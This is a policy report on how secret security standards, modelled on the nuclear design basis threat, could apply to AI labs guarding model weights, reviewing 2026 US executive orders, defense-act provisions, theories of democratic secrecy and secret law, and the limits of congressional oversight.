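# Oversight of Secret Security Standards and the Case of AI Labs

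## What is a secret security standard, and does one exist for AI labs?

A security baseline is the minimum set of protections that a government requires or expects of a type of organisation, such as nuclear power plants, airports or telephone companies. It may cover fences and guards, staff checks, computer network design and how break-ins are reported. A baseline is secret when the public may not read its decisive content, usually because that content describes what an attacker can do and which attacks the defender has prepared for. Governments have used secret baselines for decades, above all at nuclear sites. Several bodies check them: committees of Congress, inspectors general inside agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, and panels of outside experts with security clearances.

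A similar standard could apply to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It would mainly protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A government standard would have to describe the methods of foreign intelligence services, so part of it would probably be secret. The public would then have to trust that the standard, if fully met, would stop the attackers it is aimed at (adequacy), and that the labs meet it and face consequences when they do not (compliance).

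### Why part of a standard may be secret

Every security baseline depends on a judgement about who might attack, in what numbers, with what tools and with how much inside help. An agency needs that judgement before it can decide how many guards a site needs or how to build a network. Publishing it can expose intelligence sources. If a published baseline requires defence against a technique that nobody has described in public, the foreign service that uses the technique learns that American intelligence has noticed it, and may work out how.

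Publishing a standard also reveals the limit of the defence. No organisation prepares for every conceivable attack, and a baseline marks where preparation stops. If a published rule required a site to defeat six armed attackers, attackers would know to bring ten. This complicates democratic oversight, because citizens would need the information attackers most want in order to judge whether the standard is high enough.

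However, there is seldom a good reason to keep a whole standard secret. An attacker gains little from learning that a site must keep access records, or which agency inspects it. A government can publish the outline of a standard and withhold the specific numbers, as the United States does for nuclear plants.

### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, calls its central security standard the design basis threat, or DBT. A DBT is the government's description of the attack that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The Commission publishes an outline in its regulations. The attackers in it are well trained, willing to kill and to die, and able to strike at several points at once. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may have help from an employee, and may use a vehicle bomb or a cyberattack. The Commission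 withholds from the public the number of attackers, their specific weapons, and the size of the bomb. A plant's operator receives these details and must build its guard force and barriers to match.

One limit on the operator's duty is public. Under a 1967 Commission rule, an operator need not design its plant to withstand attack by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or anyone else. The state is responsible for defence against such enemies. The same division of responsibility would be hard to apply to AI labs, because foreign governments are the thieves that officials worry about most.

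The Commission tests whether a plant could defeat the attack in the DBT by staging force-on-force exercises, which are mock attacks by a trained team. Since 2005 Congress has required these at nuclear power plants at least once every three years. Planners first identify sets of equipment whose combined loss would damage the reactor core. The mock attackers carry laser gear instead of live weapons and may use no more people or tools than the DBT allows. They try to reach the equipment and simulate its destruction while the plant's guards try to stop them and controllers decide who has been hit. The operator knows the date in advance because a second shift of guards must protect the plant during the exercise. If the attackers reach everything in a set, the defence has failed and the operator must correct the weakness. A good result is better evidence of compliance than a review of paperwork,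 but it does not show whether the standard is adequate. A plant can win every exercise against a DBT that is too mild, a possibility the GAO has examined.

### Classified, withheld or merely unpublished

"Secret" can mean several things in law. Classified information is material that an authorised official has marked confidential, secret or top secret because its release could damage national security. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own security plan does not ordinarily qualify. To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, which usually follows a background investigation, and a work-related reason.

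Other material is unclassified, but a law or regulation forbids its release. The main nuclear example is Safeguards Information, a category that Congress created in 1980 for details of how plants and nuclear materials are protected. A guard or an engineer can read it without a clearance if the job requires it and they have passed a criminal-records check and been found trustworthy. Anyone who discloses it without permission risks civil or criminal penalties. The details of the DBT for power plants are Safeguards Information, while those for the few facilities that handle weapons-usable material are classified.

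If a security standard were classified, many of the AI lab employees who must carry it out would be unable to read it. Many lab employees have no clearance, and the foreign nationals among them ordinarily cannot get one. A category modelled on Safeguards Information could give more of the staff access, but it would also increase the number of people who might leak the standard.

Officials can also keep a document from the public by not publishing it, without classifying it or relying on a special secrecy rule. Anyone may then request it under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses, and the agency must justify the refusal under one of the act's exemptions. This weaker form of secrecy has mattered a good deal for AI.

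### What exists for AI labs

Between December 2025 and December 2026, Congress and the president adopted several measures related to the security of AI or to secrecy about it. The measures cover different subjects, bind different parties, and vary in how much of them the public can read.

| Measure | Subject | Public | Secret or unpublished | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Tests of AI models' cyber abilities | The order | The tests, the threshold for coverage, the framework for companies | Federal agencies; companies take part by choice |
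| Halt to assessments by the Commerce Department's testing centre, June 2026 | Reports on AI models | Earlier reports and a few later findings | Most new findings | The centre |
| NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum, June 2026 | AI in military and intelligence agencies | The main text | A classified annex | Those agencies; "willing" companies may accept help |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | Security of AI that the Pentagon acquires | The statute | Nothing by the statute's own terms | The Pentagon and, through contracts, its AI suppliers |
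| Section 6601 of the same act | Guidance against theft or sabotage by foreign states | The statute | Depends on how the guidance is issued | The National Security Agency |

### Classified tests of what models can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. He gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (frontier models are the most advanced ones). After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive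 networks, decides whether a model is covered.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

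The order's classified benchmarks measure what models can do and don't set a standard for how labs protect themselves. A lab could submit every model for testing, wait out the 30 days and still keep its weights on a badly guarded server while complying fully with the order. The tests are like a measurement of how dangerous the nuclear material in a building is, whereas a DBT describes the people who might break in. A government that wanted stricter protection for the most capable models could later use the tests to identify them. Trump mentioned cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements in the order, but as conditions on the government's access to a model before release.

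That access creates its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also found that the review could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short.

The word "voluntary" also needs qualifying. Ten days after the order, according to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the Commerce Department used an export-control power to direct the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after negotiations that the public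 could not follow. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme will remember this. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists other forms of government leverage, including contracts and research funding, and argues that the framework could become an industry standard in practice without the procedural protections of ordinary regulation.

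### The unpublished framework

A White House official told the news site Axios that the agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). Officials went over the text with a larger group of companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms attended along with OpenAI and Anthropic. On the same day, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House did not plan to release the framework and only participating companies would see the details.

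Trump had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, and outside observers expected to read it. The official replied, according to Axios, that the unclassified status of such things "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework therefore fell into the weakest category of secrecy, documents that officials simply choose not to publish. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in the autumn that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had then declined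 to produce key documents despite the agreement.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret. As Campus Technology notes, detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help malicious actors evaluate and improve their own systems. The argument is much weaker for the whole framework. A description of which agency decides, how a company can contest a decision and who qualifies as a trusted partner would be of little use to an attacker. Without that description, outsiders depend on leaks even for the framework's basic scope. Press reports suggest, for instance, that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the administration has not publicly said what it covers.

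Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world", in a post that Forlini quoted. The five senators argued that customers and allies may turn to Chinese models if they cannot predict when the government will restrict American ones. They asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority, the role of independent experts and the right of appeal in an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The request follows the nuclear pattern of a public outline with restricted details.

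### The halt to public assessments

While agencies were preparing the framework, the public also lost much of the information it had been getting from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This small unit of the Commerce Department tests frontier models in cooperation with their developers and used to publish many of its findings. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models inside the government.

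Despite the halt, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a preliminary assessment in July of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited that assessment in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary and asked why CAISI had been unable to publish other reports, and why it had stopped releasing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By 8 November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told Burke that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White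 House office.

Complaints about the halt came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, welcomed the NSA's expertise in a letter and accepted that foreign theft of AI technology was a serious risk (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He still asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses off unsafe Chinese models. CAISI's reports cover AI models rather than lab security, so the halt does not directly reduce what the public knows about lab security. But CAISI is the main federal unit for testing AI models, and its past reports gave it practice in telling the public about technical risks. Anyone writing a public summary of a secret lab standard would need the same skill and the freedom to publish.

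### Help for willing companies

A second presidential document deals more directly with protecting labs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is mostly about how military and intelligence agencies use AI. But in one paragraph Trump gave the NSA and several other agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI technology. The agencies may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, strengthen the physical and cyber security of data centres, and give technical support of the kind defence contractors get. One aim is to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

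Many of these would be part of a security baseline, but the government only offers them, and a company can decline without breaking any rule. The list also includes joint red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses. These are the closest thing in the memorandum to a force-on-force exercise. For a nuclear operator, a regulator sets the strength of the attack and can insist on repairs afterwards, but Trump gave no agency that role toward AI labs.

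The memorandum uses the word "baseline" in an order to write "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise". Trump defined that enterprise as the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The practices are for the government's own use of AI, and the order provides for their publication after review. The secret part of NSPM-11 is an annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by early September. Trump did not describe its contents further in the main text.

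*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains the theory behind the memorandum and questions parts of its execution. In it, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, says that because the government depends on AI it did not build, it makes trustworthiness a term of the contract, with termination as the penalty. Responsibility stays with commanders and agency heads. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, replies in effect that such a system works only when the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he urges Congress to continue its oversight. Both comments are mainly about AI in government hands, but they would apply at least as strongly to a lab standard that only the executive branch could read.

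### Security duties through contracts

Six months earlier, Congress had already chosen to set AI security standards through contracts. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the relevant part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law. The section directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires, and then to write it into the rules for defence contracts. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, supply chains and theft. It covers the finished product, source code, training data and, by name, model weights.

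The requirements become stricter as the risk increases. For the most capable systems, the secretary must set requirements with the most skilled cyber attackers in mind. The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which are government computer systems that support intelligence work, military command and weapons, or that handle classified information. This measure comes closer than any other in force to a security baseline for AI labs, because it identifies what must be protected, takes account of the attacker and can bind a company.

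However, it applies only to companies that have an agreement with the department, and Congress asked for requirements narrowly tailored to the technology that each company develops, stores or hosts for the department. A more powerful model that a lab keeps for its own research may well not be covered. A lab can also stop being a supplier, and it would then no longer be covered even though its weights would be just as worth stealing. Nguyen recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors after the company refused to drop contractual limits on the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

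Congress also instructed the secretary to weigh the security benefits against any slowing of AI development. It set no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to the congressional defence committees, due in mid-June 2026. It did not tell the department to classify anything. The framework is to draw on published standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and extend the department's existing certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity. The top tier might include secret requirements, since some rules for national security systems are not public.

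Section 6601 of the same act deals more directly with espionage. It directs the head of the NSA to develop guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries, by identifying weak points in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The nuclear rule of 1967 leaves defense against such adversaries to the state. But section 6601 places a duty on the NSA, and companies don't have to follow the guidance unless another rule or a contract requires it. The NSA could issue the guidance openly, in classified form, or as a public paper with a secret annex. If the government later wanted a secret baseline for labs, this guidance would be an obvious first draft.

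### A proposed regime

As of early December 2026, no federal agency has announced a binding classified security baseline for AI labs. Companies that do classified work must follow the government's rules for handling classified material, but those rules protect government secrets, which do not normally include a lab's commercial model weights. The annex to NSPM-11 could contain more than the main text suggests, but it would be an odd place to impose duties on private firms, because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies and its security partnerships depend on willing companies. Companies made voluntary promises at the White House in September. Bills before Congress would add binding duties for developers, but none is law.

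A secret security standard for AI labs is therefore a proposal with partial precursors. Evidence on how oversight of secret standards works has to come mostly from nuclear power, aviation, telecoms and intelligence, where secret rules have been in force long enough for outsiders to test them.

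## Can oversight that is itself secret count as public accountability?

The public would need assurance that a secret standard for AI labs is adequate, that the labs comply with it, and that the government updates it as attackers improve. To judge whether the standard is adequate, someone has to compare it with what intelligence agencies know about attackers, while checking compliance requires inspecting the labs or staging attacks on them. Updating the standard produces a record of dates and decisions, much of which an agency could publish without revealing what changed.

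Suppose a standard requires labs to protect their model weights against a criminal gang that attacks over the internet without inside help. Inspectors test five labs, all five pass, and the regulator correctly announces full compliance. A foreign intelligence service then bribes a system administrator, who copies the weights onto a drive. No lab broke a rule, because the standard didn't require defences against insiders. Inspectors could report the same perfect score whether the standard was excellent or useless. If two of the five labs had failed a much stricter standard, the public might have been safer, although the announcement would have sounded worse. Even if a standard is adequate at first, its protection weakens if the regulator doesn't update it for five years while attackers improve, yet the compliance figure stays at 100 percent.

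People without clearances cannot compare a secret standard with secret intelligence, so they depend on an overseer, a body that checks the regulator. If the overseer also reads, deliberates and reports in secret, the public has little information to judge by. Political theorists and lawyers disagree about whether this arrangement can be democratic.

### Secrecy under public rules

The political theorist Dennis Thompson defended some secrecy in a 1999 essay, "Democratic Secrecy". Citizens may want policies that would fail if announced, and officials cannot ask for consent to the details without revealing them. Thompson called this the "Heisenberg uncertainty principle" of secrecy. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, reads his solution as requiring that the secrecy be necessary and that there be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". For a lab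 standard, the first-order secret might be the skills and resources of the attacker that a lab must defeat. The second-order facts are who decided to withhold that description, under which law, for what reason and for how long, and who checks the decision. Citizens can argue and vote about these facts without seeing the description.

Under Immanuel Kant's publicity principle, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general principle behind it, could not withstand being made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may leave room for actual secrecy, because the test applies to the maxim rather than the action. For example, an agency can announce that it keeps secret how strong an attack labs must withstand because attackers would otherwise bring a stronger one, and the policy still works. If it withheld the standard because voters would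 find it too weak, it could not announce that reason without undermining the policy.

Mokrosinska grounds the argument more fully in the theory of authority. People accept that a democratic law binds them even when they think it mistaken, because its authority comes from a procedure they have authorised and not from the merits of its content. She argues that if citizens need not approve the content, they need not know it either, provided that the policy stays within limits they have set and somebody can hold the officials to account.

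Mokrosinska argues that a law only has to reach the people whose conduct it is meant to guide, in reply to the objection that a law cannot guide people who cannot read it. She quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who observed that most modern laws concern particular trades or professions and that it hardly matters if the average citizen does not know them. A security standard for AI labs seems to fit this argument, since only a handful of companies would have to act on it and they would have the text.

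However, secret standards differ from professional rules after an accident. Few people read building codes, but when a building collapses, a journalist or a victim's lawyer can look up what the code required. People harmed by a stolen AI model could not find out what the lab should have done to protect it. The companies that know the rule also have an interest in keeping compliance cheap. They have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. The people most likely to find the standard too lax would therefore be unable to read it, unlike the companies most likely to find it too strict. Much depends on Mokrosinska's second condition, because only an overseer can speak for the people the standard protects.

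Mokrosinska has since argued, in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), that necessity alone cannot make secrecy legitimate. Her example is the British government's refusal to release Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq. The government used a veto reserved for exceptional cases, and the Information Commissioner remarked that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional. If officials can relax the standard for secrecy whenever a new threat appears, the standard does not limit them. At best, the public may decide afterwards that it has no reason to regret what officials did, but Mokrosinska distinguishes this from having authorised it.

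Congress could avoid much of this problem by deciding in a public statute, before any crisis, which parts of a lab standard an agency may withhold. The secrecy would then rest on consent given in advance. Officials have a weaker claim to that consent when they decide document by document, as the White House did with its unpublished framework for testing AI models.

### The regress objection

In *Secrets and Leaks*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013) doubts that lawmakers and judges can keep the executive honest. He argues that they lack the relevant information and cannot judge how much harm a disclosure would do. One possible remedy is an independent court or expert panel that decides when the president must share classified information with Congress. In a commentary on the book, Sagar gives three reasons to distrust this "secrecy regulator". Its members would need deep political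 knowledge to tell a cover-up from a delicate diplomatic manoeuvre. They would have to weigh harms and benefits that nobody can measure objectively. Political factions would also try to capture the regulator, and the public, shut out of its hearings, could not tell whether they had succeeded.

The third reason leads to a regress. If citizens who distrust the executive appoint an overseer who works in secret, they need grounds to trust the overseer too, and a second secret overseer would raise the same question. According to a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar applies this argument to Congress. If a small group of members could see every executive secret, they would come under suspicion themselves, because the public could not watch them at work.

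Sagar wrote the passage before 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks showed what the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had been approving. Goitein (2016) recounts in *The New Era of Secret Law* that the court had, since 2006, secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect the phone records of all Verizon Business customers. The statute allowed collection only of records relevant to an investigation, but the judges had secretly read it to cover vast numbers of irrelevant records, provided that relevant ones were thought to be among them. Its members were real judges with the legal power to refuse, yet the court lost much of the public's trust once people learned what it had done.

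Some of Sagar's objections apply less strongly than others to a lab standard. He was writing about disputes over who should see a secret, which are partly political. Whether a skilled team can steal the weights from a lab that meets the standard is largely a factual question, which engineers can test without knowing the president's diplomatic plans. Honest experts may still disagree about how much remaining risk to accept and how much delay and expense to impose on the labs, because those are questions of values. The worry about capture applies in full, because outsiders cannot tell a panel that tested the standard thoroughly from one that approved whatever the regulator proposed.

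Sagar thinks whistleblowers and leakers expose abuses more effectively than courts or committees do. In a 2014 review for a CIA journal, also titled *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz notes that on this account Congress investigates well after a leak but cannot take the lead, because it relies on the executive for information. Sagar still finds leaking unsatisfactory as a system, since nobody elected the leakers, and he sets strict conditions on it. Among other things, a leaker must reveal actual wrongdoing, not just a policy the leaker dislikes, and must not burden national security disproportionately.

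A weak lab standard would usually fail both of these conditions. Officials who set a standard too low have probably made a poor judgement without breaking any law. An employee who leaked the evidence would also tell attackers which method works. Leaks may reveal that a company has lied to its inspectors, but they are a dangerous way to find out whether a standard is adequate.

### Secrets the public knows about

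In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) focuses on how well hidden a secret is rather than on what it contains. A secret is shallow when people know that officials are withholding something, and deep when they do not know there is anything to ask about. Pozen treats depth as a scale that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

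Pozen argues that the people who know a secret need to be a diverse group, but not always a large one. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. If several Justice Department lawyers learn of it, the group has hardly grown, but it now includes people whose main job is to enforce the law, and they may try to stop the plot. Similarly, showing a secret lab standard to one computer security specialist with no stake in the regulator's reputation would improve oversight more than showing it to ten more officials from the same agency.

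The depth of a secret also determines which public remedies are available. Using the Freedom of Information Act or bringing a lawsuit requires knowing roughly what to ask for, so these tools are of little use against deep secrets. Pozen prefers duties to disclose in more general terms. Congress can require the executive to report what types of action it has taken, why, and under what legal authority, while the particulars stay secret or go only to members of Congress.

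If Congress created a lab standard by public statute, the standard's contents would be a shallow secret, but the regulator could still create deeper secrets within it. It might exempt one company's research computers, or quietly reduce the strength of the attacker that labs must prepare for, and outsiders who knew that a standard existed would have no reason to suspect the change. Pozen acknowledges that a secret's depth depends on how generally one describes it. "The government has a secret standard for labs" is a shallow secret, while "the standard no longer covers insiders" may be a deep one. Mokrosinska limits her defence to shallow secrets, so to stay within it the regulator would have to tell the public whenever it granted an exemption or changed the threat description, even if it withheld the details.

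Such notices carry some risk, because intelligence services piece small facts together into larger pictures. Thieves might infer from a change announced a week after a break-in that someone had noticed them. Pozen replies that citizens and allies can also piece facts together, sometimes in ways that improve policy. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that shallow secrets can conceal illegal conduct too, which limits the value of shallowness. The public may know that a standard exists and when it last changed without knowing whether it is any good.

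### Secret law

Lawyers have approached the same problem by asking whether a government may bind people with rules the public cannot read. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill, quoted in Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards*, defines secret law as "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished". Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) found it in all three branches of the federal government. In Congress it takes the form of classified addenda to the reports that accompany defence and intelligence bills. Rudesill's *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* reports that, over 36 years, 68 statutes contained 124 provisions that appear to give legal force to material in 94 such addenda.

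Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, treats any binding government pronouncement that sets a standard for future conduct as law, even if it binds few people. A mandatory standard for five AI labs would qualify. She would also call it secret even if congressional committees could read it, because members have less incentive to oversee an agency rigorously when their constituents are not watching.

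Goitein considers secret law worse than secret operations because a law lasts longer, applies more widely and expresses a society's values. Secrecy also makes laws worse when it prevents outside experts from commenting on drafts. She adds that general rules seldom need to be secret, because they omit the names, dates, targets and sources that make an operation sensitive.

Her last point holds for every part of a security standard except the description of the expected attack, which is a general rule but still useful to attackers. The other parts include who must comply, how often inspectors visit, what penalties follow a failure and how a company can appeal. Labs that had the text would not face the injustice of being punished under rules they could not have known, which gives secret law much of its bad name, but outsiders would still be unable to criticize the text.

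Neither author demands the immediate end of all secret law. In a post on Just Security, Rudesill accepts that it can reflect a sincere wish to bring secret activities under legal control. His remedies and Goitein's overlap, and several of them suit a lab standard well:

- Rudesill would make openly enacted laws supreme over secret ones. The secret part of a lab standard could then add detail to the duties in a public statute but could not weaken them.
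- He would forbid secret crimes, so any criminal penalty for a lab would have to rest on a published offence.
- He would have officials post a public notice, which he calls a "bell ringer", whenever they make new secret law. Goitein proposes a public index listing each secret rule by date and general subject.
- Goitein would let a body of senior officials from several agencies decide what to withhold, and only where disclosure is highly likely to lead to death, serious injury or significant economic or property damage. The strength of the expected attack might meet that test, but the name of the agency that inspects labs would not.
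- She would limit secrecy to four years, with two renewals at most, each needing the unanimous approval of that body. Rudesill suggests that secret laws should expire or become public after about the same time.

The time limits would make officials review the standard by a date the public knows, but they need some adjustment for labs. Publishing an old threat description while labs still relied on the defences built for it would show attackers where those defences stop, and letting the rule lapse would leave labs with no standard. Congress could instead require the regulator to review and reissue the secret part every few years and to announce that it had done so.

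The 2018 law review article *Secret Law* proposes, among other reforms, that the scope of secret law should be public and that public rules should govern secret law. This is close to Thompson's position. Critics of secret law and its moderate defenders therefore agree on much of what should be public. Their proposals mainly address how an agency keeps a secret, so a regulator could follow all of them and still write a standard that is too weak.

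### Five tests for an overseer

Someone with access therefore has to examine the standard itself, and the arguments above suggest what to ask about any body given that job.

| Test | Question to ask | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can it read the full standard, the intelligence behind it and the inspection results? | The regulator chooses what it sees |
| Independence | Can it criticise the regulator without putting its budget, its members' careers or its allies at risk? | Members belong to the party in power or come from the agency |
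| Competence | Can it judge whether a given attack would defeat the required protections? | It defers to the regulator's experts |
| Power | Can it force a change, or make it costly to refuse one? | The regulator may ignore its advice |
| Informing the public | Can it say something that would have been different if the news were bad? | It issues the same reassurance every year |

A body that lacks expertise tends to defer, even when it has access and legal authority. The Claremont review describes a lawsuit, decided in 1980, in which the activist Morton Halperin sought the names and fees of private attorneys the CIA had hired. The agency argued that an analyst could infer the size of a covert operation from the legal bill. The judge ruled for the CIA, explaining that a court without expertise in the subject must give "substantial weight to agency statements". A judge asked whether a lab's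 network could resist a foreign intelligence service would probably defer too.

Overseers can have good access to information and still lack power. Manosevitz notes that selected members of Congress receive regular briefings on intelligence activities but cannot lawfully disclose those activities or investigate them in public unless something else brings them to light.

The last test is harder to pass than it looks. If a panel would call the standard "robust" whatever it found, the public learns nothing from the word. People have some reason to believe a panel that reports an improvement if it has previously said in public that a standard was inadequate or that the regulator rejected its advice. The statement must also address the right claim. An overseer who reports that every lab passed inspection has told the public that the labs comply with the standard, but not whether the standard is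 adequate or gets revised.

### Using several overseers

No single body is likely to pass all five tests, so a natural response to Sagar is to combine several with different weaknesses. A committee with power but little technical skill could work alongside a technical panel that can only advise. Mokrosinska discusses two designs of this kind. In one, a small group sees the secret first and can vote to pass it to a larger group, so members of the small group know that others may later review their work. In the other, the majority and the opposition take turns chairing the oversight body, as in Germany, so that at least one side has a motive to look for problems.

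This works only as far as the overseers' mistakes are independent. Suppose three overseers each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious weakness. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose the regulator gives all three the same file and, in one case out of five, leaves the evidence out. Nobody finds the weakness in those cases, so the chance that all three miss it rises to about 22 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027). Adding a fourth overseer who reads the same file lowers the figure only to about 21 percent. If the fourth can gather evidence directly from the labs, with the same 30 percent chance of missing the weakness, the figure falls to about 7 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an independent source of evidence helps more than another reader of the regulator's reports.

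Each additional overseer is also another party that could leak the secret. Manosevitz credits Sagar with showing that most reforms either worsen oversight or merely add layers to it. *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?* (2015), a study of American intelligence oversight, goes further and argues that stronger oversight mechanisms lead to greater secrecy.

Even a well-designed group of overseers does not fully end the regress, because the public must still trust that their mistakes are independent and that a dissenting member could speak. Later disclosure can provide some evidence of this. Once a lab has repaired a weakness, an overseer could publish what it had reported at the time, and outsiders could compare that with its earlier public statements. Over the years, these disclosures would build a track record. But they would come too late to correct the standard in question, a drawback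 that Mokrosinska recognises in all retrospective disclosure. The delay is serious for a standard protecting model weights, since nobody can reliably recover every copy of a stolen file.

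## What can congressional committees with access to secrets see and do?

Members of Congress are the only potential overseers of a secret standard for AI labs who answer directly to voters. They can also change the law behind the standard and refuse to fund the agency that runs it. But usually only a few dozen members and their committee aides see an agency's secrets, which they read in a guarded room and may not discuss outside it.

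### How a secret reaches a committee

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because the executive branch treats their election as sufficient proof of trustworthiness. House members must sign a secrecy oath before they see classified material, and members of both chambers need a work-related reason to read a particular document. Their aides do need clearances, which executive agencies grant. Both chambers limit the number of cleared aides in a member's personal office, so many of the cleared experts work for committees.

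The committees also need a law that requires the agency to share information with them. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may inform only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two committees. The general duty would cover the NSA's intelligence about foreign thieves who target AI labs, but it might not cover a security standard for private companies, because such a standard is a form of regulation. Congress would be wise to include a separate duty to share the standard in the law that creates it.

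Classified documents stay in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. Committee members can return to them for years, and their staff can compare a new version of a standard with the old one. Other members of Congress usually need the committee's permission to see the documents. An agency can also brief a whole chamber at once. In September 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, sought a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful AI models, limits technology transfers to China and prepares for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Such a briefing informs more members than committee access does, but a senator who hears an hour's presentation and has no cleared engineer to consult afterwards cannot easily tell whether a lab's defences would work.

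### Which committee would take charge

Several committees could claim jurisdiction over a security standard for AI labs. The Congressional Research Service lists the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among the agencies with tasks under the June 2026 executive order on AI testing, and different committees oversee these agencies.

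| Committees | Likely claim on a lab standard | What they would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate Intelligence | Intelligence about attackers; the NSA's guidance on defending AI | Experience of regulating companies |
| House and Senate Armed Services | Security terms in Pentagon contracts; the NSA's place within the department | Authority over labs that do no defence work |
| Senate Commerce; House Science; House Energy and Commerce | NIST and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Routine access to intelligence about attackers |
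| House and Senate homeland security committees | CISA and the protection of critical infrastructure | Authority over the NSA and the Commerce Department |
| Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs | Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June | A general role in computer security |

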